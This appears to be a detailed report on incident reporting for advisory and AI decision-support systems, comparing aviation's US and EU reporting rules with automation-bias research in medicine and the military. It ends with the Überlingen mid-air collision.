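# Incident reporting for AI systems that advise but do not act: aviation, other safety-critical fields and the military

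## What counts as an incident when a machine only gives advice?

Incident reporting means telling an outside body when something has gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong, in work that can hurt people. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and armed forces all do it, partly because the law requires it and partly because investigators can learn from a small mishap before a large one happens. Most of the rules developed to deal with equipment failures and human mistakes. Neither category fits well for some equipment now in use, which gives warnings or recommendations and leaves the decision to a person.

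An advisory system is any machine, AI or not, that warns or recommends and leaves the action to a person. One example is an airliner's collision avoidance system, which tracks nearby aircraft and, when one comes too close, instructs the pilots to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. This instruction is called a resolution advisory, and on most aircraft the pilots carry it out by hand.

An AI decision-support system is an advisory system whose output comes from a trained model, which is software that developers fitted to many examples instead of writing out every rule. In a hospital, it might be a program fitted to past patients' records that estimates who on a ward is developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and alerts a nurse. In the military, it might be used by a targeting cell, the group of analysts and officers who select and check targets for a commander. *AI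 Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a military scenario in which the system combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. An analyst picks a target and requests strike options. When the target prepares to move, the system produces a new option with a larger blast radius and an updated estimate of civilian harm, and a commander and a military lawyer weigh the risk. People make every decision in this scenario, but the system produces the options and estimates they consider.

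*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) excludes physical control from decision support. Guiding a missile onto its target or steering a swarm of drones does not count, because no person is using the output to make a decision. Some software may be advisory at one moment and something else the next. In early demonstrations the paper describes, one assistant analysed intelligence, proposed courses of action and also sent commands directly to a vehicle.

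### Accidents, incidents and near misses

Civil aviation has the most developed vocabulary. In *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), the United Kingdom's Air Accidents Investigation Branch defines an accident to a crewed aircraft as an event between boarding and leaving that kills or seriously injures someone, damages the aircraft enough to need major repair, or leaves it missing or out of reach. The branch also lists what counts as a "serious injury", including more than 48 hours in hospital and burns over more than 5% of the body.

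The term "incident" is broader and covers any other occurrence in the operation of an aircraft that affects or could affect safety. A serious incident is one that nearly became an accident. *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, from Malta's accident investigation bureau (BAAI), reproduces the international wording and notes that the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". The British examples of serious incidents include a near collision that called for an avoiding manoeuvre and a landing on a closed runway.

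In general use, a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Aviation routinely collects reports of near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions written for AI and finds that they disagree on whether to include them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from press reports, includes "near harm" events. The definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm, as does the European Union's AI Act in its definition of a "serious incident". European aviation law, by contrast, uses "serious incident" to mean a disaster that almost happened.

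The split matters more for advisory systems than for most machines because a person can often catch bad advice before it causes damage. Each catch is a near miss, which a scheme that counts only harm does not record. Sidhu and colleagues add that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses.

### The parts of a reporting duty

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists questions that anyone designing a reporting system has to settle: which events people report, what information they give, who must report and who may choose to, and who receives the reports. The designer also has to decide how quickly a report is due and what protects the person who files it, and these two choices determine much of what happens in practice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs reporting in civil aviation, sets rules on all of these points.

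| Part of the duty | What the aviation regulation provides |
|---|---|
| Who must report | Named individuals, among them the pilot in command, air traffic controllers, and people who design, build, maintain or load aircraft |
| Trigger | An event in a listed category that may pose a significant risk, such as a near collision, a fuel problem, a system malfunction or a crew-related event |
| To whom | The employer's reporting system, which passes the details to the national authority or the EU's aviation safety agency |
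| How fast | 72 hours for the individual and 72 hours for the organisation, each counted from when they learn of the event; if the organisation's analysis finds a risk, early results within 30 days and final ones, in principle, within three months |
| Protection | Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, authorities may not use reports to assign blame, and national databases hold no names |

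What counts as an incident depends mostly on the trigger, the condition that makes an event reportable. The European Union's list includes triggers that describe what broke, such as a structural defect, and triggers that describe what happened, such as a near collision. The second type applies whether the cause was a failed instrument, a poor instruction or a pilot's mistake.

### Why safety fields run two channels

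Mandatory reporting is a legal duty on named people or organisations to report listed events to an authority. It gives good coverage, but according to ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, people may supply the bare minimum and, if they expect to suffer for reporting, work hard to avoid situations that require it. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual (SMM)*, carried by its outlet Uniting Aviation, adds that mandatory systems tend to gather more information about technical matters, such as hardware failures, than about human performance, which bears directly on machine advice. ICAO therefore tells states to run a voluntary system as well.

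Many of the voluntary systems are confidential, meaning that the operator knows who the reporter is but withholds the name from regulators and employers. An anonymous scheme takes no name, which is safer for the reporter but prevents the operator from asking follow-up questions. The United States has run its Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 and Britain has run a confidential programme since 1982. ICAO lists others in countries including Canada and Japan. NASA runs the American system, collecting reports on behalf of the aviation regulator.

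Confidential reports help explain why people acted as they did, but they are a poor way to count incidents because nobody knows how many go unreported. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. They recommend that AI have both mandatory and voluntary reporting channels, plus a third for the public and journalists.

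Mandatory reporting can also be confidential. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, cites the aviation regulation as evidence that a duty to report is compatible with not punishing the person who reports. That is legally correct, but pilots and mechanics may not believe they will go unpunished, and ICAO attributes willingness to report largely to the benefits and risks that people perceive.

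The promise is called just culture: honest mistakes go unpunished, but gross negligence and wilful violations do not. The European Union protects people whose conduct is "commensurate with their experience and training". A person who followed a machine's advice as trained would seem to qualify easily. It is less clear whether someone who approved a hundred recommendations in an hour without reading them would. The regulation withdraws protection only for wilful misconduct, or for a manifest and severe disregard of an obvious risk that amounts to a profound professional failure and causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Those conditions are hard to meet, and the employer may have set the pace of approvals. The protection does not override national criminal law.

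### The dosing case

Suppose a hospital uses an AI decision-support system to recommend doses of a blood thinner that the kidneys clear from the body. Late in a night shift, a physician properly trained on the system opens the record of a patient whose kidneys are failing, accepts the system's recommendation and orders the drug. By morning the patient has bled into the brain and will not fully recover.

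At least three sequences of events could have led to what happened that morning. In one, the system malfunctioned. Its link to the laboratory had failed, so it calculated the dose from a two-week-old kidney test, and it did not display the warning it should have.

In another, the system worked as specified and its advice was wrong. It received every test result, but the records used to train it contained few patients like this one, and the dose it recommended was too high. An engineer examining the system afterwards would find nothing to repair. Probasco and colleagues write that models are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from those they were trained on. For instance, a model trained to spot flooded buildings in aerial pictures of Houston would not necessarily do well in Germany.

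The physician may instead have misread correct advice. The screen gave the correct daily total, but the physician took it for a single dose, and the patient received that amount twice.

A rule that requires a report when a system malfunctions covers only the failed laboratory link, and only if somebody looks for the failure. It does not apply when a working model gives bad advice or the physician misreads good advice. A rule based on harm would cover all of these cases, since the patient is injured in each, provided that someone connects the injury with the recommendation. It would still miss the night when a pharmacist noticed the dose and cancelled it. Sidhu and colleagues describe an ongoing debate about whether mandatory reporting should extend to such near misses.

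The reporting form can further narrow what gets recorded. One European Commission template, which Sidhu and colleagues compare with others, includes the question "What went wrong with the system?" A reporter could truthfully answer "nothing" about the misread dose, although a clearer screen might have prevented the injury. The OECD's framework suits such cases better because it includes overreliance and human error among the causes a reporter can select.

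An inquiry could classify all three versions as "human error". The physician could have checked the current kidney result, which was in the chart. A more careful colleague might have questioned the high dose. The misreading was the physician's. These statements are all true, but any one of them would let the hospital close the file without examining the system. ICAO warns that people usually attach the label "human error" afterwards to behaviour that may have made sense at the time, and that counting such errors does little to improve safety.

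An organisation can go as far as prosecuting people for a software fault. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives a British example in which a faulty accounting system at the Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local branches. The software was not AI, and the sub-postmasters had not followed its advice. The over-trust was among those who read its figures and found mass theft easier to believe than a software fault. In contrast, Kahn and colleagues note that when cars with automated features crash, people often blame the software, even where the driver's misuse played a part.

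### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give machine output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, as when the physician follows a recommendation for too high a dose. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Misreading a correct recommendation is neither kind of error.

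Experimenters have measured the strength of automation bias for decades, but it can be hard to establish that it was present in a single case. If the chart showed failing kidneys and the physician still accepted a recommendation for an ordinary dose, automation bias is a fair explanation. If no information within reach contradicted the recommendation, accepting it was reasonable and the fault lies in the advice. To distinguish the two cases, an investigator needs to know what else was on the screen, how much time the physician had and how often the system had been right before. A log of software faults contains very little of this. Kahn and colleagues trace over-reliance to the system's design and the organisation's policies as well as to the user, so even a clear finding of bias does not mean that the user was the only cause.

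Omission errors are harder still to report. Suppose the dosing system normally warns of dangerous drug combinations but fails to warn of one. The physician takes the absence of an alert to mean the combination is safe and prescribes both drugs. The system gave no bad recommendation for the physician to accept, so someone on the ward would have to realise that an alert should have appeared before anyone could file a report.

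## How often do people follow wrong machine advice?

The rate varies widely between experiments. In one study, US military cadets followed wrong recommendations about 8% of the time. In another, undergraduates at a simulated flight display followed them about 65% of the time. Both groups could have checked the advice against the information in front of them. The studies differed in their participants, tasks and counting methods, so their rates are not directly comparable.

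Most of the research is on commission errors, because an experimenter can easily give people a bad recommendation. Omission errors are harder to study because the system has to miss something, and the researcher has to know whether the person would have noticed it without the system.

### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

The early experiments were in aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes one from 1992 in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of that group did so. Of the pilots who used a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

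The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier then separated the two kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's final report for NASA on part of this work, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

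The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students working without an aid missed 0.18. Neither group received a prompt for these events, so the difference came from having a machine that usually gave one. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

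These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors. The group with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 out of 100 events, compared with 84 for the group without it. An airline or hospital could therefore be right to install such a system even if it introduces a new kind of error.

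Professional experience did not prevent these errors. A 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of airline-type "glass cockpit" aircraft, which use computer displays, in situations where they could make both omission and commission errors. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots in the study were more prone to omission errors.

### AI advice in a military task

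*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examines the question in a national security setting with a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Some of its identifying features were partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

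Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds where they could. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with how much they knew about AI and had used it. It was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. The effect is modest. None of these percentages is an error rate, because they include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one.

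A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), comes closer to one. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

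| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate of doing so when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The estimated rates are better for comparison with other experiments because they leave out rounds where the advice was right, in which nobody could follow wrong advice. By that measure, the cadets made fewer than half as many errors as the public sample. They knew more about AI, but neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted errors once the researchers accounted for which group a participant was in. Military training is a plausible explanation, but the design cannot isolate its effect, and the cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after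 the public did. The experiment could not measure omission errors because participants always received advice before they could correct an answer.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also looked for the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting machine advice in favour of one's own judgment even when the machine is known to be more reliable. They conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but their figures make that hard to accept. The advice was correct in roughly half the rounds, so the 44% or 45% of all rounds counted as aversion amounts to about nine in ten of those with correct advice. Many participants must already have given the right answer and had no reason to change it, and the count appears to treat them as having rejected the advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence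 in a first answer.

Medicine offers better evidence of underuse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have rejected good answers or failed to ask for them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten. It also found studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts, or lost trust sharply after seeing a system make errors within its expected range. Underuse matters for incident reporting too, because a patient may be harmed when a nurse dismisses a correct sepsis alert, and the system's log will still show that it worked.

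### Clinicians given wrong advice on purpose

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of whether trained doctors can resist bad advice. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, the 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received suggestions without errors, while the researchers inserted clinically significant mistakes into some of the other group's suggestions. About 70% of each group consulted the model. The doctors exposed to the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, despite their training and their freedom to ignore ChatGPT.

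A second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a remedy by randomising 72 AI-trained physicians into two groups. All of them could consult a newer version of ChatGPT on six cases, and its recommendations contained deliberate errors in three. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because both groups received the errors, the result measures the value of the warning but doesn't measure how much damage the bad advice did. The traffic-light colours also came from language models, so they could be wrong too.

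Specialists looking at images also follow wrong machine advice, though perhaps less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of assessments an expert who had been right without it changed to a wrong answer on its advice. Earlier medical studies had found such reversals at rates of 6% to 11%.

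People may also follow advice they have reason to doubt. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors reading breast images, trainees changed the patient's management to fit the AI in 19.4% of cases where they had categorised the image correctly but the AI estimate was wrong. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

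Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows the machine without checking readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person has seen that evidence and follows the machine anyway. Making contrary evidence easier to find should help with the weak form, but it would have done little for a trainee who had already read the image correctly.

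### What raises and lowers deference

Time pressure has an inconsistent effect on how much people rely on machine advice. Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathologists a time limit for half the images. Under the limit, the pathologists did not abandon correct answers more often, but they relied more on the AI and made larger errors. In one earlier experiment the paper cites, time pressure increased reliance on automation, and in another it reduced reliance. Researchers have also found automation bias in people doing a single task, such as reading an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), so it does not require a heavy workload. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors should not count as automation bias when they result from an employer leaving no reasonable time for checking.

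The effort of checking seems to matter more reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise finds that people defer more to advice that is hard to verify, and that explanations of the machine's reasoning do not consistently help and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. For the physician prescribing a blood thinner at night, a current kidney result beside the recommended dose might help more than a paragraph explaining the dose.

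Experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. In a mammography experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, the least experienced radiologists were the most likely to follow its advice, although wrong advice reduced accuracy at every level of experience. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, an experiment on ear infections, found that medical students and the least experienced physicians had trouble telling good advice from bad. They most often followed wrong advice and also most often failed to change their diagnosis when the advice was right.

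The experienced pilots' omission errors suggest the opposite. This may be because experience of a task helps people form their own opinion to check the machine against, while long experience of a dependable machine gets them used to relying on it. In research that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite, people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, which supports the second part of this explanation. The habit can also carry over from one machine to another. In earlier work on over-reliance, Kahn and colleagues describe a study in which drivers who began with a capable automated system trusted other systems just as much, though these might be less capable.

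People who are confident in themselves generally defer less. In the nine-country survey, people who had done well in the practice rounds changed their answers less often. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the matched public hardly responded to the difference. The cadets were behaving sensibly, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Jovchevski and colleagues report that bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's own analysis.

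There is only weak evidence that holding people accountable makes them less likely to follow wrong machine advice. In the 1998 study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but an employer cannot create that feeling just by telling pilots they are responsible.

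Skitka's group tested several other remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Having a second crew member, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction, and telling students beforehand that they must check all made no difference to either kind of error. Teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but it did not reduce omission errors. An organisation that adds a second reviewer as its main safeguard should probably test whether that reviewer catches errors.

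### From the laboratory to operations

Laboratory rates may overstate how often people follow wrong advice in ordinary work, because researchers plant errors far more often than a useful product would make them, and nobody is hurt if a participant accepts bad advice without checking it. They may also understate it, because participants know they are being watched and have not spent a year using a system that is nearly always right.

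The best field evidence is about the benefits of AI advice. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found at screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, did not fall. This is a strong result for radiologists working with AI, but it does not show how often they accepted a wrong suggestion. A system can improve average results and still mislead people in some cases. Sánchez rates the evidence of harm from reliance as much weaker, because it comes from single studies or limited designs that cannot establish the size of the effect.

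People supervising a model can also catch its errors. In the randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists used a model whose responses contained no planted errors. They reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the responses, and the paper concludes that cardiologists supervising the model usually identify such errors. The 6.5% is the cardiologists' own count, so it leaves out any they missed.

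*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the result was unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. This is probably the closest figure to an operational rate, but it covers only one machine and one diagnosis. Multiplying it, or any laboratory figure, by the number of recommendations an AI system makes in a year would not give a sound estimate of incidents. The experiments do establish that people will follow some wrong advice even when they have the means to catch it.

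### Errors that their victims do not notice

Experimenters know which recommendations were wrong because they planted the errors, but hospitals depend largely on staff to notice them, and staff who defer to the machine are not likely to do so. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the decision aid was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not vary with the aid's accuracy. The clinicians it misled therefore had no particular doubt that might have prompted them to recheck the diagnosis or report the error.

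When the pilots in the 1998 study explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who shut down an engine because of a false warning might sincerely report that other instruments had confirmed it. An investigator relying on that account would conclude that the pilot had checked, and might never consider automation bias.

User reports will therefore tend to include wrong advice people caught and omit wrong advice they followed, unless someone later traces an injury back to it. Suppose a system gives 100 wrong recommendations in a year. Staff catch 80 and report half of those, so the hospital receives 40 reports and 20 errors pass unnoticed. The next year, staff trust the system more and catch only 40 of another 100. If they still report half, the hospital receives 20 reports and 60 errors pass unnoticed. Reports have halved, which looks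 like an improvement, but staff have followed three times as many wrong recommendations.

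## What must be reported in civil aviation when a system only warns or recommends?

People who follow wrong advice without noticing the error will not report it as wrong. Civil aviation partly avoids this problem by requiring people to report certain listed events whether or not anyone suspects a mistake. For example, when a collision avoidance system issues a resolution advisory, that advice can itself create a duty to report.

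ICAO writes the international definitions, which countries put into their own law. The United States adds a short list of events that aircraft operators must report at once. The European Union has much longer lists, which apply to pilots, air traffic controllers and others.

### The international definitions

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, governs accident investigation. Like the British definition, its definition of an accident depends on the outcome, not the cause. If a crew follows a bad instruction from a machine and hits a hill, that counts as an accident just as a crash after an engine failure does. From 26 November 2026, the annex also covers remotely piloted aircraft that hold an airworthiness certificate or fly under an operator's authorisation.

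A serious incident is harder to identify, because the definition requires a "high probability of an accident". *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022), an Australian Transport Safety Bureau paper for an ICAO meeting, explains a test that ICAO added in 2020. The investigator first asks whether the event could credibly have become an accident. If so, the investigator looks at the defences that remained between the event and an accident. The event is a serious incident if few or none remained, and an ordinary incident if several would have had to fail together.

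The defences include the crew, their training, air traffic control and alerts, so a machine's warning counts as a defence. In the bureau's example, two aircraft come too close on a possible collision course. If both crews received and followed resolution advisories, the defences were probably effective and the event is an incident. If the aircraft passed within 100 feet of each other and the controller noticed only then, it is a serious incident.

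The difference matters because Annex 13 obliges states to investigate serious incidents involving aircraft over 2,250 kg, but not ordinary incidents. An encounter resolved by machine advice may therefore get no independent investigation. This is a sensible use of limited investigators, but it means they see fewer cases in which the system worked. The bureau also notes a suggestion that states investigate too few serious incidents, since each state decides for itself what qualifies. Its answer is to have people report everything on ICAO's list of examples and let investigators judge the severity afterwards.

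One of those examples covers cases where a system gives no warning. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), which carries the list into European law, includes near collisions that required an avoiding manoeuvre and those where "an avoidance action would have been appropriate". Two aircraft that nearly hit each other while neither crew received a warning would fit the second description.

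### The American list

In the United States, an aircraft's operator, usually the airline, must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal accident investigator, of any accident and of certain serious incidents. This duty is in part 830 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* gives the text in force in October 2026.

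Most of the listed incidents involve broken equipment, such as a flight control malfunction, the loss of a propeller blade or the failure of more than half the cockpit displays. A few describe an event without specifying its cause, such as landing an airliner on a taxiway. The tenth entry covers resolution advisories issued when the aircraft is on an instrument flight rules flight plan, as airliners normally are, and following the advisory is necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision.

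According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB first proposed this entry in 2004, partly because its investigators wanted to be notified consistently when crews believed they had faced a collision hazard, and partly to meet ICAO's standard on near collisions. The NTSB (2010) published the final rule along with four other new kinds of reportable incident. Unlike the present text, that rule also required operators to report advisories in Class A airspace, the high-altitude area where controllers separate all traffic, even if there had been no substantial risk.

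According to the NTSB's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (2015), the board had hoped to learn whether the equipment functioned properly, whether crews were receiving improper advisories and how effective the system was in general. After several years of reports, it concluded that it had learned enough and could drop the Class A requirement. Pilot and airline associations supported the change in informal discussions. AIN's *Class A Airspace ACAS Reporting Revised* (2016) reported that nobody filed an objection, and the narrower rule took effect in February 2016.

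The narrower rule covers correct advice much better than wrong advice. If a faulty system advises a crew to climb when the other aircraft would have passed safely below, following the advisory was not necessary to avert a collision. On a plain reading, the rule therefore does not apply, even if the climb created a new danger. A second advisory prompted by that danger might qualify. The 2010 version would have required a report of the first advisory too, at least in Class A airspace, but it would also have produced many reports about encounters that posed no danger.

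The notification must be immediate but can be brief. The operator must file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but for a listed incident only if the board asks for one. The operator must also preserve the flight recordings and other records. For machine advice, this matters more than the written report because the recordings show what advice the system gave the crew.

Part 830 has no equivalent of the European promise that employers will not penalise people for what they report, and the notification includes the pilot in command's name if it is available. Pilots who want confidentiality can also report to NASA's voluntary scheme. Part 830 does not apply to aircraft operated by the armed forces or intelligence agencies.

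### The European lists

Regulation 376/2014 defines an occurrence as a safety-related event that endangers someone or could do so "if not corrected or addressed". The definition covers near misses, including those in which a person caught the problem, but reporting is mandatory only where the risk may be significant.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) turns this general duty into lists. The list for flight operations includes several events that involve warnings or displays:

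- any resolution advisory
- the activation of a "genuine" terrain warning, from equipment that alerts pilots when they are about to fly into the ground
- the misinterpretation of an automation mode, or of any other information on the flight deck, that endangered someone or could have done so
- a defect in an indication system that misleads the crew
- any event where human performance contributed, or could have contributed, to an accident or serious incident.

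The entry on misread automation is unusual because it applies even when the equipment is working and its display is correct. An autopilot can hold an altitude, follow a descent path or keep a fixed rate of descent, and a pilot who mistakes one mode for another may expect the aircraft to do something it will not do. The physician in the dosing case who mistook a daily total for a single dose made the same sort of mistake, and a pilot who made the equivalent one would have to report it.

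The word "genuine" narrows the terrain entry. If the equipment sounds a false warning, the crew has no duty under that entry, although the entry on misleading indications may apply if there was a defect. The entry on resolution advisories has no such qualification. The two lists therefore treat the same events quite differently:

| Event involving an airliner | Has an entry on the US immediate-notification list | Has an entry on the EU lists |
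|---|---|---|
| Resolution advisory needed to avert a substantial collision risk, and the crew follows it | Yes | Yes |
| The same advisory, but the crew ignores it | Yes | Yes |
| Resolution advisory with no substantial collision risk | No | Yes |
| Near collision in flight with no advisory | No | Yes |
| Genuine terrain warning | No | Yes |
| Misread automation mode that could have endangered the aircraft | No | Yes |

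Any of these events would be reportable in the United States if it led to an accident or matched another entry on the American list. The fourth row is the hardest omission to justify, because the list covers a near collision in the air only when the collision avoidance system issues an advisory, and a failure to issue one is at least as worrying as an unnecessary advisory. Europe has a separate, shorter list for small aircraft, which includes near collisions that require an emergency manoeuvre but leaves out resolution advisories and misread automation.

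European Union law also protects the people who report. Besides banning penalties by employers, it bars national authorities from starting proceedings over unintentional infringements that they learn of only through a report, subject to national criminal law and the exceptions for grave misconduct. People mentioned in someone else's report are protected too, unless they had a duty to report the same event and deliberately did not. So a controller who knows that a pilot will report an advisory has good reason to report it as well.

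### From advisory to report

Suppose two airliners are converging over Germany because a controller has cleared one of them to climb through the other's level. Each carries TCAS II, the usual collision avoidance system. It sends a signal to the other aircraft's transponder (a radio that replies with identity and altitude) and estimates how soon the two will be closest. Between 20 and 48 seconds before that point, it alerts the pilots to the traffic. This alert prepares them but is not an instruction to manoeuvre.

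The gap keeps closing, and with 15 to 35 seconds left the system issues resolution advisories. The two aircraft exchange data so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend. Each pilot should begin to respond within about five seconds. The crews tell the controller they are following an advisory, and the controller stops giving them instructions that affect their flight path until they report that the conflict is over.

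The resolution advisory alone makes the encounter reportable, so the captain of each aircraft has 72 hours to report it to the airline. The airline has 72 hours from learning of it to pass the details on. The controller has a separate duty to report, because resolution advisories are also on the list for air navigation services. The two captains and the controller may therefore report the encounter independently, and a report from any of them brings it to an authority's attention.

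Over Ohio, both aircraft were on instrument flight plans, but the airlines would first have to judge whether following the system's advice was necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision. If the aircraft would have passed a few hundred feet apart, it clearly was, and each operator must contact the NTSB immediately and keep its recordings. If the climbing aircraft was about to level off safely below the other, the system may have reacted only to that aircraft's high rate of climb, and the operators need not notify the NTSB.

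The advisory is a workable trigger for reporting because nobody has to decide whether the system gave advice. The system issues it at a definite moment, in a small, fixed vocabulary. An airliner's flight data recorder normally stores it, so an airline that routinely analyses its recorder data can find advisories that its crews failed to report.

Pilots also have a prescribed response to the advice, so an investigator can compare what the pilot did with what the pilot should have done. Without one, it is hard to say whether a pilot who departed from the advice made an error or used good judgment. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, lists the NTSB's mandatory notification rule among the related regulations in *AC 120-55C CHG 1* (2013), its guidance to airlines on using the system.

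The hazard is equally well defined. The system is meant only to prevent a collision with another aircraft in the next minute or so, and radar tracks show afterwards how close the aircraft came. The duty to report also begins when the system issues the advisory, whatever the crew does next. A rule that applied only when a crew followed bad advice would miss every case in which a crew rejected good advice, as happened in one of the worst collisions in European aviation.

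### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing were on crossing paths at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev carried 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, and the Boeing carried two pilots. One controller in Zurich was working two consoles. Maintenance had disabled part of the ground system that would have warned of the conflict, and the main telephone lines were out of service.

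The controller noticed late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds after that instruction began, the collision avoidance systems advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that the system was advising a climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the advisories, repeated the instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

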